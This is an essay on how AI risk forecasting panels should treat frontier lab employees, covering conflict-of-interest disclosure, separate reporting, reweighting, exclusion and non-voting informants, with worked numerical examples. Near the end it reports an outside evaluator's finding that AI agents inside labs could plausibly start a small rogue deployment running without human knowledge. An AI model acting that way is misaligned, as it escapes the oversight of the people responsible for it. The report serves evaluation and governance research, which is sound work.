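Outside experts should answer the same disclosure questions as lab employees. Anyone can now buy Anthropic shares, and a campaigner's organisation may raise more money when people are frightened of AI. If only lab employees had to declare their interests, readers might wrongly assume that everyone else had none.

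Organisers could print each forecast under its author's name, list names and employers without the answers, give totals for each group, or just say that some panelists may have interests. Saeri and colleagues combined a list with a general statement. Many of their panelists are listed as co-authors with their affiliations, others are named in the acknowledgements, and the rest chose to stay anonymous. The statement says that some "may hold positions in organizations with commercial or policy interests". It adds that the study collected answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, which limits how far individual interests could affect the results.

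Averaging can dilute the effect of one panelist's interests, but it does not remove a bias that many panelists share. A count of the panelists with such interests would therefore have been more useful than the word "some". For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues did report how many of their industry panelists worked at five leading companies.

### Can disclosure make advice worse?

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosing a conflict of interest can hurt the people disclosure is meant to protect. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes two experiments in detail.

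In one experiment, 147 students acted either as estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in six jars, or as advisers. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate, others when the estimator guessed too high. A note disclosed this conflict to some estimators but not to the rest. Advisers also earned a bonus for recording their own best estimate, so the researchers could measure how much they exaggerated.

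Advisers exaggerated by $3.32 on average when the conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when the note disclosed it. Estimators who read the note trusted the advice less, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their guesses missed the true value by $6.69 on average, compared with $5.14 for estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

Coin jars were an awkward test because people tend to underestimate their value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The other experiment therefore asked 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers saw tax valuations and the prices of similar homes, but estimators didn't. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for four rounds and had to copy out the disclosure by hand.

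| Experiment | Conflict of interest | Adviser's exaggeration | Estimator's average guess | Estimator's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars (average value $18.16) | None | $0.82 | $14.21 | $1.64 |
| | Hidden | $3.32 | $16.81 | $1.59 |
| | Disclosed | $7.10 | $18.14 | $1.25 |
| Houses (average price $190,384) | None | $1,142 | $202,529 | $1.86 |
| | Hidden | $31,351 | $221,209 | $1.37 |
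| | Disclosed | $51,562 | $229,605 | $0.87 |

In the experiment with houses, disclosure led estimators to discount the advice by about $14,400 more, but the advice was about $19,300 higher. The difference in the estimators' average guesses was not statistically significant, though the fall in their pay was.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest might make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel freer to give biased advice once the listener has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

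Other researchers have found that disclosure helps, and *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three such lines of work. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and listeners got feedback. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah did when professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell when an adviser was lying. For example, advisers in Koch and Schmidt's experiment knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave a figure outside it. Cain was defending earlier work, but the objection seems sound.

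On an AI panel, disclosure seems likely to help with forecasts that can soon be checked. If a lab employee exaggerates a benchmark forecast for next year, the error will be visible once the result is known and the scoring rule will penalise it, much as in the experiments where disclosure worked. An employee who gives a low probability of catastrophe by 2100 faces neither check, and nobody can show that the estimate wasn't sincere.

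Panelists also have less reason to exaggerate than the advisers did, because one answer barely moves a panel's median, whereas an adviser's pay depended on one person's guess. But moral licensing doesn't depend on influence. An employee who knows that the report will label lab employees' answers may take less care to correct for their own optimism. Nobody has tested this on an AI panel. A cautious organiser could collect the declarations when panelists enrol, well before they make forecasts.

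### Do readers discount what they are told?

Disclosure also depends on readers knowing how to use it. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) studied medical articles whose authors had disclosed ties to drug companies. These articles got more citations than others, probably in part because companies seek out better researchers. But among articles of more similar quality, experts were less likely to recommend an article to family doctors if it had a disclosure. This suggests that expert readers discount such work, though it doesn't show whether they discount it by the right amount.

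Less expert readers may not manage even that. In an experiment described in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the US after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. One group read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, and another that it came from someone trying to push it down. A third group read only that the source might be trying to influence them, and a fourth that the figure was random. The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

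A policymaker who reads that a panel put a risk at 22%, and that some panelists worked for AI companies, would have to guess how many did, how far their answers differed from the others' and in which direction. Cain thinks disclosure should help people who know how much to discount, such as institutional investors. Panel organisers can give ordinary readers the same help by publishing the result without the lab employees' answers.

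### Names and candour

Publishing names would let outsiders check that the panelists are real and qualified. It might also make panelists more careful, because a bad forecast would embarrass them. But this second benefit may be weaker when panelists' conflicts of interest are also disclosed. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar experiment, found that concern for their reputation made advisers less self-serving only when their conflict of interest was not disclosed.

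Publishing names also puts lab employees at risk of reprisal. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), the Centre for the Governance of AI's survey of 51 experts, addressed this by collecting opinions in one questionnaire and names in another. It listed the 33 people who agreed to be named, but withheld the demographic data and written comments so that nobody could work out who had said what. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the comparison between lab staff and everyone else.

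Even if a list of panelists omits their answers, an employer can see who took part, which may be enough to cause trouble for an employee who didn't ask permission. The list can also reveal opinions when a group agrees. If a report names four employees of one lab and shows that all four put the risk above 10%, their managers know that each of them did.

Most panels would probably do best to let panelists choose whether to be named, keep names separate from answers, and always publish how many panelists come from each group. Readers learn more from knowing that 12 of 150 panelists work at labs than from knowing who the 12 are. If readers doubt the panel's quality, an independent auditor can check the full list in confidence.

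### Results with and without lab employees

Separate reporting can show how lab employees' answers differ from other people's and how much they change the overall result. A large difference may have little effect if the panel includes few lab employees. Karger and colleagues reported the difference in their survey of economic forecasts, where AI company employees were one of five groups. To show the effect as well, a panel should publish the overall figure, the figure without lab employees, and the figure for lab employees alone.

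Organisers need to decide in advance who goes in which group. Schuett and colleagues let respondents choose more than one sector, so someone with jobs at a lab and a university could belong to both. To remove the labs' influence, organisers should count anyone with a current lab post as a lab employee and report former employees separately if there are enough of them, because former employees may have an outsider's freedom but still own shares in the lab.

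With and without figures can accidentally reveal a single person's answer. If *m* is the mean of the whole panel, *m*₀ the mean without lab employees, and *s* the lab employees' share of the panel, then the lab employees' own mean is

*m*₀ + (*m* − *m*₀)/*s*.

Suppose a panel of 50 has one lab employee, and its mean is 21.0% with that person and 20.2% without. Readers can then work out that the employee answered about 60%, because 20.2 + 0.8 × 50 = 60.2. Rounding both means to whole numbers would hide this, since 21% and 20% are consistent with almost any answer above 20%. It is also much harder to work out one person's answer from medians.

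The same subtraction can reveal a small group's mean even when a report withholds it. If a report leaves out the mean for four lab employees but gives a mean of 20% for all 100 panelists and 19% for the other 96, anyone can work out that the four averaged 44%. A panel that hides one group's mean therefore also has to hide or merge another group's.

### How small is too small?

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues had nine panelists who said they worked at a frontier AI company. Suppose nine such people give risk estimates of 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%. The median is 10%. If a colleague who thinks 25% had answered instead of the person who said 5%, the median would have been 20%. If the organisers had chosen the nine at random, the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, 3% to 40%, would be a 96% confidence interval for the median of the employees they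 were drawn from.

A larger group gives a more precise median, but precision improves slowly with size. LEAP's expert forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems for 2040 had a standard deviation of roughly 30 percentage points. If answers follow a bell curve with that spread, the standard error of the median is about 12 points for nine people and 7 points for 27, the number of AI company employees in the economic survey.

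Groups shrink further when panelists answer only some of the questions. In the Delphi study, between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. If frontier company staff were spread evenly across the risks, between one and six of them would have rated each, and a separate figure for company staff would have been one person's opinion on the risks with the fewest raters.

Schuett and colleagues left groups of fewer than five out of their statistical tests. Five is also a reasonable minimum for privacy, but readers can't learn much about lab employees in general from five people. It would be sensible to publish nothing about groups of fewer than five, only a median and range for groups of five to nine, and fuller results for groups of ten or more, always stating the group's size.

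An organiser with too few lab employees to report separately can merge them with staff from other AI companies. But most of the merged group may then work outside the frontier labs, as LEAP's industry category shows. Merging employees with different jobs can also hide disagreement. If 12 safety researchers average 30% and 12 product staff average 6%, together they average 18%. If outside experts also average 18%, a reader might conclude that working at a lab makes no difference.

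Researchers can also get a steadier figure by merging questions instead of people, reporting how far lab employees differ from others on average across a whole survey. Schuett and colleagues did this for 50 proposed safety practices. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), lab staff averaged 1.54, civil society 1.36 and academics 1.16, although no single practice showed a significant difference. This protects individuals well, because nobody can recover one answer from an average over 50 statements. But it can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The test that found the overall differences treated the survey's 2,285 ratings as separate observations, even though they came from only 51 people and someone who tends to tick "strongly agree" does so repeatedly.

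### How LEAP reweights its answers

LEAP uses raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Suppose a panel of 100 has 8 lab employees and the target is 18. The organisers multiply each lab employee's weight by 18/8, or 2.25, and everyone else's by 82/92, or about 0.89. They then adjust for age in the same way, then for gender, and so on. These later adjustments may shift the lab share slightly, so the organisers repeat the cycle until all the shares are close to their targets.

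Murphy and colleagues use raking to reweight their expert answers by experience, age, gender, continent, education, ties to Effective Altruism and employment at a top lab. They also give computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists each a quarter of the total weight. In the first survey, the reweighting raised top-lab staff's share of the panel from 8% to 16%, a little short of the 18% target. On average, each of their answers then counted about 2.2 times as much as another expert's.

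Reweighting usually had little effect on the results. In each of the first three surveys, the typical change in an expert median was zero. The largest changes were a fall of 0.38 standard deviations and a rise of 0.28. A change of 0.38 standard deviations would be about 11 percentage points on a question with as much disagreement as the Millennium one, so reweighting can matter for individual questions.

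These changes come from all the weights together, so they don't isolate the effect of giving lab employees more weight. The reweighting also cut the share of people with ties to Effective Altruism from 28% to 12%. If both groups expect fast progress, the two adjustments may largely have cancelled out. LEAP's organisers could check this by removing the lab target, raking again and comparing the results.

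Raking also can't make the lab employees who answered more typical of those who didn't. It matches each characteristic separately, so a panel could have the right shares of lab employees and people with ties to Effective Altruism even if most of its lab employees had such ties and few of their colleagues did. Giving the panel's lab employees more weight would then make the panel less representative of lab opinion.

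Reweighting magnifies careless answers more when a group is small. Saeri and colleagues suggest that future studies could reweight their panels across stakeholder groups. Raising nine frontier company staff out of 227 to LEAP's 18% target would require counting each of their answers more than five times as much as anyone else's. One careless answer among the nine would then distort the result as much as five from other panelists.

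### What a change in weight does

Suppose lab employees put the chance of some event at 40% and everyone else averages 20%. If lab employees have a share *s* of the weight, the panel's mean is

40*s* + 20(1 − *s*) = 20 + 20*s*.

The mean is 20% without lab employees, 21.6% when they have 8% of the weight and 23.2% when they have 16%. Doubling their weight adds 1.6 points, even though their estimate is twice everyone else's.

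The effect on the median depends on how the outside experts' answers are spread. Suppose 30% of them answer exactly 20%, with 35% below that and 35% above. The median then stays at 20% until lab employees have more than 23% of the weight. This is true even if every lab employee answers 99%, which at a weight of 16% would raise the mean to 32.6%. But if the outside experts' answers are spread evenly between 0% and 40%, the median moves about as much as the mean.

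| Lab employees' share of the weight | Mean | Median, if many outside experts answer 20% | Median, if outside answers are evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| 8% | 21.6% | 20% | 21.7% |
| 16% | 23.2% | 20% | 23.8% |

A median protects a panel well against a few extreme answers, but less reliably against a group whose answers are all moderately high. An unchanged median also doesn't show that lab employees agree with everyone else.

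### What share should they have?

LEAP's 18% is the share of top-lab staff among the experts on its initial invitation list. The organisers built that list to represent the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They aimed for ten people from each of the five highest-ranked labs and six from each of the next ten, using separate rankings for computing power and performance. They could reasonably have chosen 20 and 12, which would have raised the target share. So 18% isn't an estimate of the share of AI experts who work at top labs, let alone the share of relevant knowledge they have.

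Weighting groups by headcount makes sense if the aim is to describe what a profession believes. Pollsters weight their samples to match the electorate because every voter has one vote. But when a panel is trying to estimate a fact, a large group doesn't necessarily deserve a large weight, since two hundred employees who have all seen the same test result have only one piece of inside information between them.

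Lab employees' share of the relevant knowledge also changes with the question. One lab may have nearly all the unpublished evidence about how well an unreleased model will perform, but a lab employee may know less than a hospital manager about how quickly hospitals will adopt AI. A fixed target of 18% would probably give lab employees too little weight on the model's performance and too much on hospital adoption.

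Organisers can show the result at several target weights for lab employees instead of defending one. In the example above, suppose a government would act if the panel's mean reached 25%. Lab employees would need a quarter of the weight for the mean to get that high, so the government's decision is the same whether they have 8% or 16%. If a decision changes between two defensible weights, readers should know that it depends on how far they trust the labs.

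### A reporting template

A panel could give readers most of what they need in one short table for each important question. The numbers here are invented but match the worked example.

| | Lab employees | Outside experts | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the panel | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Answered this question | 12 | 138 | 150 |
| Joined the panel but skipped this question | 5 | 4 | 9 |
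| Declared equity in an AI company | 11 | 30 | 41 |
| Median answer | 35% | 20% | 20% |
| Middle half of answers | 20–60% | 10–30% | 10–30% |
| Mean answer | 40% | 20% | 21.6% |
| Mean with lab employees at 16% of the weight | – | – | 23.2% |
| Mean with lab employees at 50% of the weight | – | – | 30% |

A note underneath should say how many labs the 12 employees came from and how many worked at the largest one, since 12 answers from one company are weaker evidence than 12 from six. The row for skipped questions shows that five of the 17 lab employees on this panel declined to answer, compared with four of 142 outside experts. If those five declined because they had inside information, the 40% leaves out the employees who knew the most, and reweighting the other 12 answers cannot recover what they knew.

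## When should lab employees be excluded or heard without a vote?

Disclosure, separate reporting and reweighting all leave lab employees on the panel. An organiser can also exclude them, or let them speak but not vote. Whether either option is wise depends mostly on what the panel is judging and who will use the result.

### The case for keeping them out

Exclusion is easiest to defend when a panel grades the labs themselves. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers gave nine AI companies letter grades for their safety practices in six domains. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a B is worth 3. Anthropic came first with 2.66 and OpenAI second with 2.28. With so few reviewers, one person's bias can change the ranking. If one of the seven had worked at OpenAI and had marked OpenAI up and Anthropic down by 1.4 points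 in every domain, that alone would have put OpenAI first, assuming all seven graded every domain.

The stakes are higher when a panel's answers feed into regulation. If a government will order outside audits of every frontier lab once a panel's median estimate of some harm exceeds 10%, lab employees on the panel help decide whether their employer must pay for an audit. Anyone who dislikes the outcome can attack it on those grounds. Some regulators therefore act without proof that an interest has changed someone's answer. The European Union's food safety authority (EFSA, 2025) counts as a conflict any interest that people could reasonably see as compromising an expert's independence. It bars current industry employees and investors from its scientific panels and doesn't let experts assess their own work. The voting record of the FDA's advisers suggests this caution is justified.

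Excluding lab employees may also make a panel more credible with the public. Readers who learn that lab employees helped to produce a reassuring number have to guess how far to discount it, and the experiments on disclosure suggest that many people guess badly. If the panel has no lab employees, readers don't have to make that guess, and the organisers can tell a sceptical journalist that nobody on the panel works for a lab. Excluding them from a large survey reduces accuracy only slightly, because they have made up only about 4% to 8% of the main panels, and so few people can hardly move the median.

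That is a good argument if the panel is mainly meant to persuade a distrustful audience, but a weaker one if it is mainly meant to get the answer right. Organisers could address much of the concern by publishing the result both with and without the employees' answers.

### What current bodies do

The Future of Life Institute chose its seven reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". No lab employee set a grade, but the labs supplied much of the information that the reviewers graded. The institute sent 35 questions to each of nine companies, and five replied. It acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies report and has to assume that they are telling the truth.

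The main international review of AI risk, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), divides the work similarly. It lists more than 30 writers with their affiliations, none of them at a frontier lab. Eighteen industry organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed a draft, but the writers decided which comments to use and kept full control of the text. This works well for a review of published research, because a lab that spots an error can usually point to a paper. The report also draws on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose regular panel includes lab employees, so some lab employees' estimates may have reached it indirectly.

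Q16 PBC, the company behind a planned quarterly assessment of how close AI is to superintelligence, called Frontier Watch, asked that panelists not work at any of the labs they assess. Its call for volunteers argued that the assessment shouldn't rely on the heads of frontier labs, who all have "a clear conflict of interest". The rule doesn't cover the volunteers who gather evidence or write the reports, and it would admit a panelist who had left a lab the week before and still owned shares. The first full cycle is scheduled for October 2026.

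Generalizing from lab chiefs to all lab staff is questionable, because the lab employees on LEAP's panel apparently didn't share their leaders' most extreme forecasts. Frontier Watch also includes questions about capabilities, where employees have the most to add, so it loses more from the rule than the AI Safety Index loses from a similar one.

Bodies that seek agreement among labs, governments and academics tend to include lab staff. A lab is more likely to act on a document that its staff helped write. The participants in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The experts and contributors for the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and Baidu.

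### What exclusion costs

The most obvious loss from excluding lab employees is inside information, which matters a lot for forecasting next year's capabilities and very little for estimating the risk of extinction by 2100. Less obviously, exclusion leaves a panel of people who didn't join a lab, and they are not a neutral sample of the field.

Excluding lab employees can shift a panel's estimate even if nobody is biased by money or loyalty. If half of a field's 1,000 researchers give some AI breakthrough a 70% chance and the other half give it 30%, their mean is 50%. If 60% of these optimists about progress and 20% of the sceptics work at labs, the researchers outside are 200 optimists and 400 sceptics, and their mean is about 43%. Recruiting more outsiders wouldn't help, because they come from the same pool. On questions about harm, excluding lab employees could instead raise the estimate,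 since some researchers have turned down lab jobs because they think the work is too dangerous.

Organisers may also struggle to find enough qualified people, and excluding all lab employees makes this harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts on how to estimate risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Participants thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both the field at risk and how AI is developing, and that such people are rare.

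A strict policy doesn't guarantee a panel without financial ties. *Recruitment errors* (2017), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, found financial conflicts of interest among 46% of the 211 experts on EFSA's panels, down from 59% in an earlier assessment. The group applied a stricter standard than EFSA's, so these experts had not necessarily broken EFSA's rules. But EFSA still had trouble satisfying its critics, even though it could recruit from a whole continent and in sciences much older than AI safety.

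### The collider reviews

The safety review of the Large Hadron Collider is a more extreme case. Before the collider started up near Geneva in 2008, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, had set up a safety group in 2007. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), all five members were physicists from CERN's theory division. One had co-written the paper that the group's report relied on, and the paper's other author was expecting a visiting post at CERN.

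Johnson, a law professor critical of how CERN handled the question, thinks finding disinterested experts might have been impossible. By CERN's account, half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. The rest belonged to the same close-knit community.

The case for the Large Hadron Collider's safety changed over time. In 1999 physicists said that no collider could make black holes in the foreseeable future. In 2001 two teams showed that, on certain assumptions, this one could. A 2003 CERN report said that any such black holes would quickly evaporate, but the next year a prominent physicist questioned the theory behind this. The 2008 paper used a different argument, based partly on observations of white dwarf stars. Johnson thinks this history could indicate that the physicists were working towards a conclusion they had already reached. In 2010 John Ellis, a CERN theorist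 who had worked on a safety report, called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". His reason was that the answer to every new worry was the same, that cosmic rays have long been causing similar collisions in nature.

The collider has run for years without making a dangerous black hole, so the insiders appear to have been right. That doesn't show that their review was good enough to catch a mistake. Johnson points out that when a calculated risk is tiny, the chance of an error in the calculation matters much more. If the calculation gives one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw and that the true risk is then one in 10,000, the overall risk is about

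0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000001,

or one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Five colleagues with the same training are likely to overlook the same flaw, so even one competent outsider could add a good deal.

Outsiders could check CERN's argument because the physicists had published it. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed it in a paper, and the physicists answered some of his points. An outsider who doubts a lab's assessment of an unreleased model usually can't see the evidence. But AI panels have many more outsiders to choose from, since 82% of the experts on LEAP's initial list worked somewhere other than a top lab. AI resembles the collider mainly on questions about what is happening inside the labs.

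### Outside experts have interests too

A panel that excludes lab employees may still have other conflicts of interest, some of which are harder to see. A professor may depend on a lab's grants or consult for the lab. Someone who has spent years warning about AI, or mocking the warnings, would find it embarrassing to change sides. A non-profit's donors may have invested in the labs.

The AI Safety Index, whose reviewers are about as independent as any in the field, has several ties to industry and advocacy. One reviewer founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and another initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. A third regularly advises industry leaders. Yi Zeng, also a reviewer, co-leads the World Internet Conference programme to which Alibaba Cloud staff contributed, and Alibaba Cloud is one of the nine companies in the index. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future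 of Life Institute, which publishes the index, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now.

None of this shows that anyone graded unfairly. Anthropic ranked first with only a C+, and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. Connections like these are normal in a small field, and a panel that excluded everyone with them would have few members.

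EFSA limits its experts' financial ties to industry. Private companies may provide up to 25% of an expert's research funding on the panel's subject. A past job or consultancy on that subject generally disqualifies someone for two years. EFSA ignores investments over which the expert has no influence. Similar rules for an AI panel would exclude a professor who gets 40% of their relevant research funding from a lab. They would also exclude anyone who had bought Anthropic shares, but not someone whose pension fund had bought them. The organisers would still have to decide whether to count a grant from a charitable foundation whose money comes from lab shares.

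### Three models for hearing people without a vote

Other fields have found ways to use people's knowledge without letting them make the decision. When IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, judges whether something causes cancer, it brings in "invited specialists" who have knowledge the working group needs but also a conflict of interest (IARC, 2019). They join the discussions and may help write about how people are exposed to a substance, but they don't write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. Observers have a smaller role and may speak only if the chair invites them to.

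EFSA's "hearing experts" have a smaller role than IARC's specialists. They present information and answer questions, but may not take part in discussing, drafting or voting on an opinion. EFSA publishes their declarations of interest without screening them, because they have no part in the decision. Inf'OGM, a French outlet that reports critically on genetically modified crops, calls this a blind spot. The criticism has some force, since a person can influence a panel without voting.

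US studies of earthquake hazards divide experts by task. Resource experts only supply data, and evaluator experts make the judgments. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) updates the guidelines for these studies, which a committee first wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. People can be resource experts without having a conflict of interest, so asking a lab engineer to take that role doesn't imply that the engineer is untrustworthy. This could make the arrangement easier for labs to accept.

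Industry may still object to the result. The American Chemistry Council, a US trade association, complains that IARC doesn't put its working groups' conclusions through independent peer review. An AI panel should expect similar complaints and could publish the labs' written objections alongside its estimates.

### How an AI panel could do it

A panel of 30 outside experts might have to estimate the chance that an AI agent causes a serious security breach at a frontier lab within a year. The organisers would first give them a packet of public evidence and collect a private estimate from each. They would also send every lab the same written questions, such as how many incidents it has recorded, how it monitors its agents and which tests it has run. The panel should ask for an engineer who does this work, since a lab left to choose might send someone from its communications team. IARC publishes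 participants' names and interests about two months before a meeting so that others can report omissions. An AI panel may have to move faster, but a week or two would be enough for the same check.

At the briefing, each informant presents the facts and says which subjects are off limits. The panelists then ask questions, ideally with help from an outside evaluator who has worked with several labs. The chair keeps the informants to the facts. For example, an informant may report that the lab recorded 14 incidents last year, but should leave the panelists to judge whether the lab has the problem under control.

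The informants then leave, because some panelists may want a job, a grant or data from a lab and will speak more freely once its representative has gone. After a discussion, each panelist gives a second estimate in private, and the organisers publish the median estimates from before and after the briefing. If the median fell from 20% to 12%, readers would know how much the panel's answer depended on what it had heard from the labs.

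A persuasive speaker could cause the same fall as a convincing fact. To check for this, the organisers could choose half the panelists at random to read the informants' answers without meeting them. With 15 people in each half, this test would detect only a large difference. The organisers could also ask the informants for estimates, keep these sealed until the panel has finished, and publish them without counting them in the panel's result. Over several years, this would help show how accurate lab employees are.

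A lab may offer to share more if the panelists sign a confidentiality agreement. Panelists who signed would then have the same trouble explaining their answers that lab employees have now, and any who owned shares in a listed lab might be unable to trade them legally. IARC asks its working groups not to use inside information from a meeting until it has published the full results. An AI panel would often do better to accept a little less information so that it can publish its reasons.

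### What informants leave out

Taking away a lab employee's vote doesn't necessarily reduce their influence. Suppose 30 panelists give an average risk estimate of 20%. If an employee joins them and votes 5%, the mean falls by about half a point. If the employee instead speaks without voting and persuades each panelist to lower their estimate by three points, the mean falls by three points, about six times as much.

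Informants can also mislead a panel without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to present. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, and the lab has run six independent tests. A reassuring result is twice as likely if the model is safe, and a worrying one is twice as likely if it is unsafe. Three results are reassuring and three are worrying, so they cancel out and the estimate should stay at 20%. But if the informant mentions only the reassuring ones, and the panel doesn't suspect that others were left out, the odds that the model is unsafe fall from 1:4 to 1:32, which lowers the panel's estimate to about 3%.

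The best defence is to ask for a list of all the tests before asking for any results. The panel would then know that three were missing and could ask why. It could also ask each informant to confirm in writing that the lab has left out nothing that would change the panel's assessment. An informant might still sign in good faith without knowing about a colleague's tests, and labs sometimes have sound security reasons for silence. A voluntary panel can't force labs to answer. Four of the nine companies didn't return the Future of Life Institute's survey, for example, but a regulator with legal powers could get more answers.

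### Former employees

Former employees know how a lab works and no longer need its permission to join a panel, but their knowledge of its models soon goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI in January 2026 would have missed the acceleration in pretraining that began in February. EFSA's two-year rule would exclude them until 2028, when they would have little new technical information to offer. In AI, a waiting period long enough to weaken former employees' loyalty to the lab would also make most of their inside information outdated.

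Leaving a lab doesn't remove every conflict of interest, even for people who kept no shares. Some resign in protest or lose their jobs, and may judge the company harshly. Others leave on good terms, and may hope to return or to sell it something. A panel that finds former employees through the news will mostly recruit from the first group, because people who leave quietly to start a company don't usually get news coverage.

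Former employees' knowledge of how a lab makes decisions probably stays current longer than their knowledge of its models. Years after leaving, they may still be able to explain who can stop a release or what happened the last time a safety team objected, which makes them useful informants on the lab's conduct.

### Outside evaluators with access

Evaluators can have fresh information without working for a lab. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but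 couldn't make one that would be very hard to shut down. An employee of one lab could not have made that assessment for all four companies.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it. METR acknowledged that because it depended on their cooperation, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Those omissions may have been reasonable, but an evaluator that needs to be invited back has a milder form of a lab employee's conflict of interest. A panel that has to compare labs would lack the comparisons METR avoided.

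The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes practice at its member firms. It says outside assessments can help to confirm safety claims and build confidence in them "in appropriate contexts". A panel needs evaluators who are equally free to report that a claim is wrong.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues also suggest research into assigning evaluators to labs at random, which would stop a lab from picking a friendly one. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their evaluators' financial ties to the company, role in its governance and commercial dependence on it. A panel could ask evaluators the same questions. Evaluators who have seen several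 labs' systems and don't depend on any lab for income would make good voting members, while the others would be better heard without a vote.

### Choosing an option

An organiser can combine these options, for example by hearing lab employees without a vote on questions about their own labs but counting their answers to questions about benchmark scores. Former employees and outside evaluators can fill some of the gaps where current employees have no vote.

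| Option | Kind of question it suits | Use of the result it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Include lab employees and count them equally | Capabilities over the next year or two, where results will soon expose any bias | Research and planning, where accuracy matters more than appearances |
| Include them and disclose affiliations | The same, and broader questions about AI's effects on the economy and society | Published forecasts for readers who know the field |
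| Report their answers separately | Long-run catastrophe, and anything else on which the two groups may disagree without a way to settle it | Advice to policymakers, who can see whether the conclusion depends on the labs |
| Reweight the answers | What AI experts as a profession believe | Surveys of opinion; a poor basis for a decision that changes with the weights |
| Hear them as non-voting informants | Unreleased models, safeguards and unpublished incidents | Regulation and safety reviews that need facts from the labs |
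| Exclude them | Grades for named labs, and forecasts of a lab's conduct that the public record can support | Public scorecards, and rulings that someone may challenge in court |
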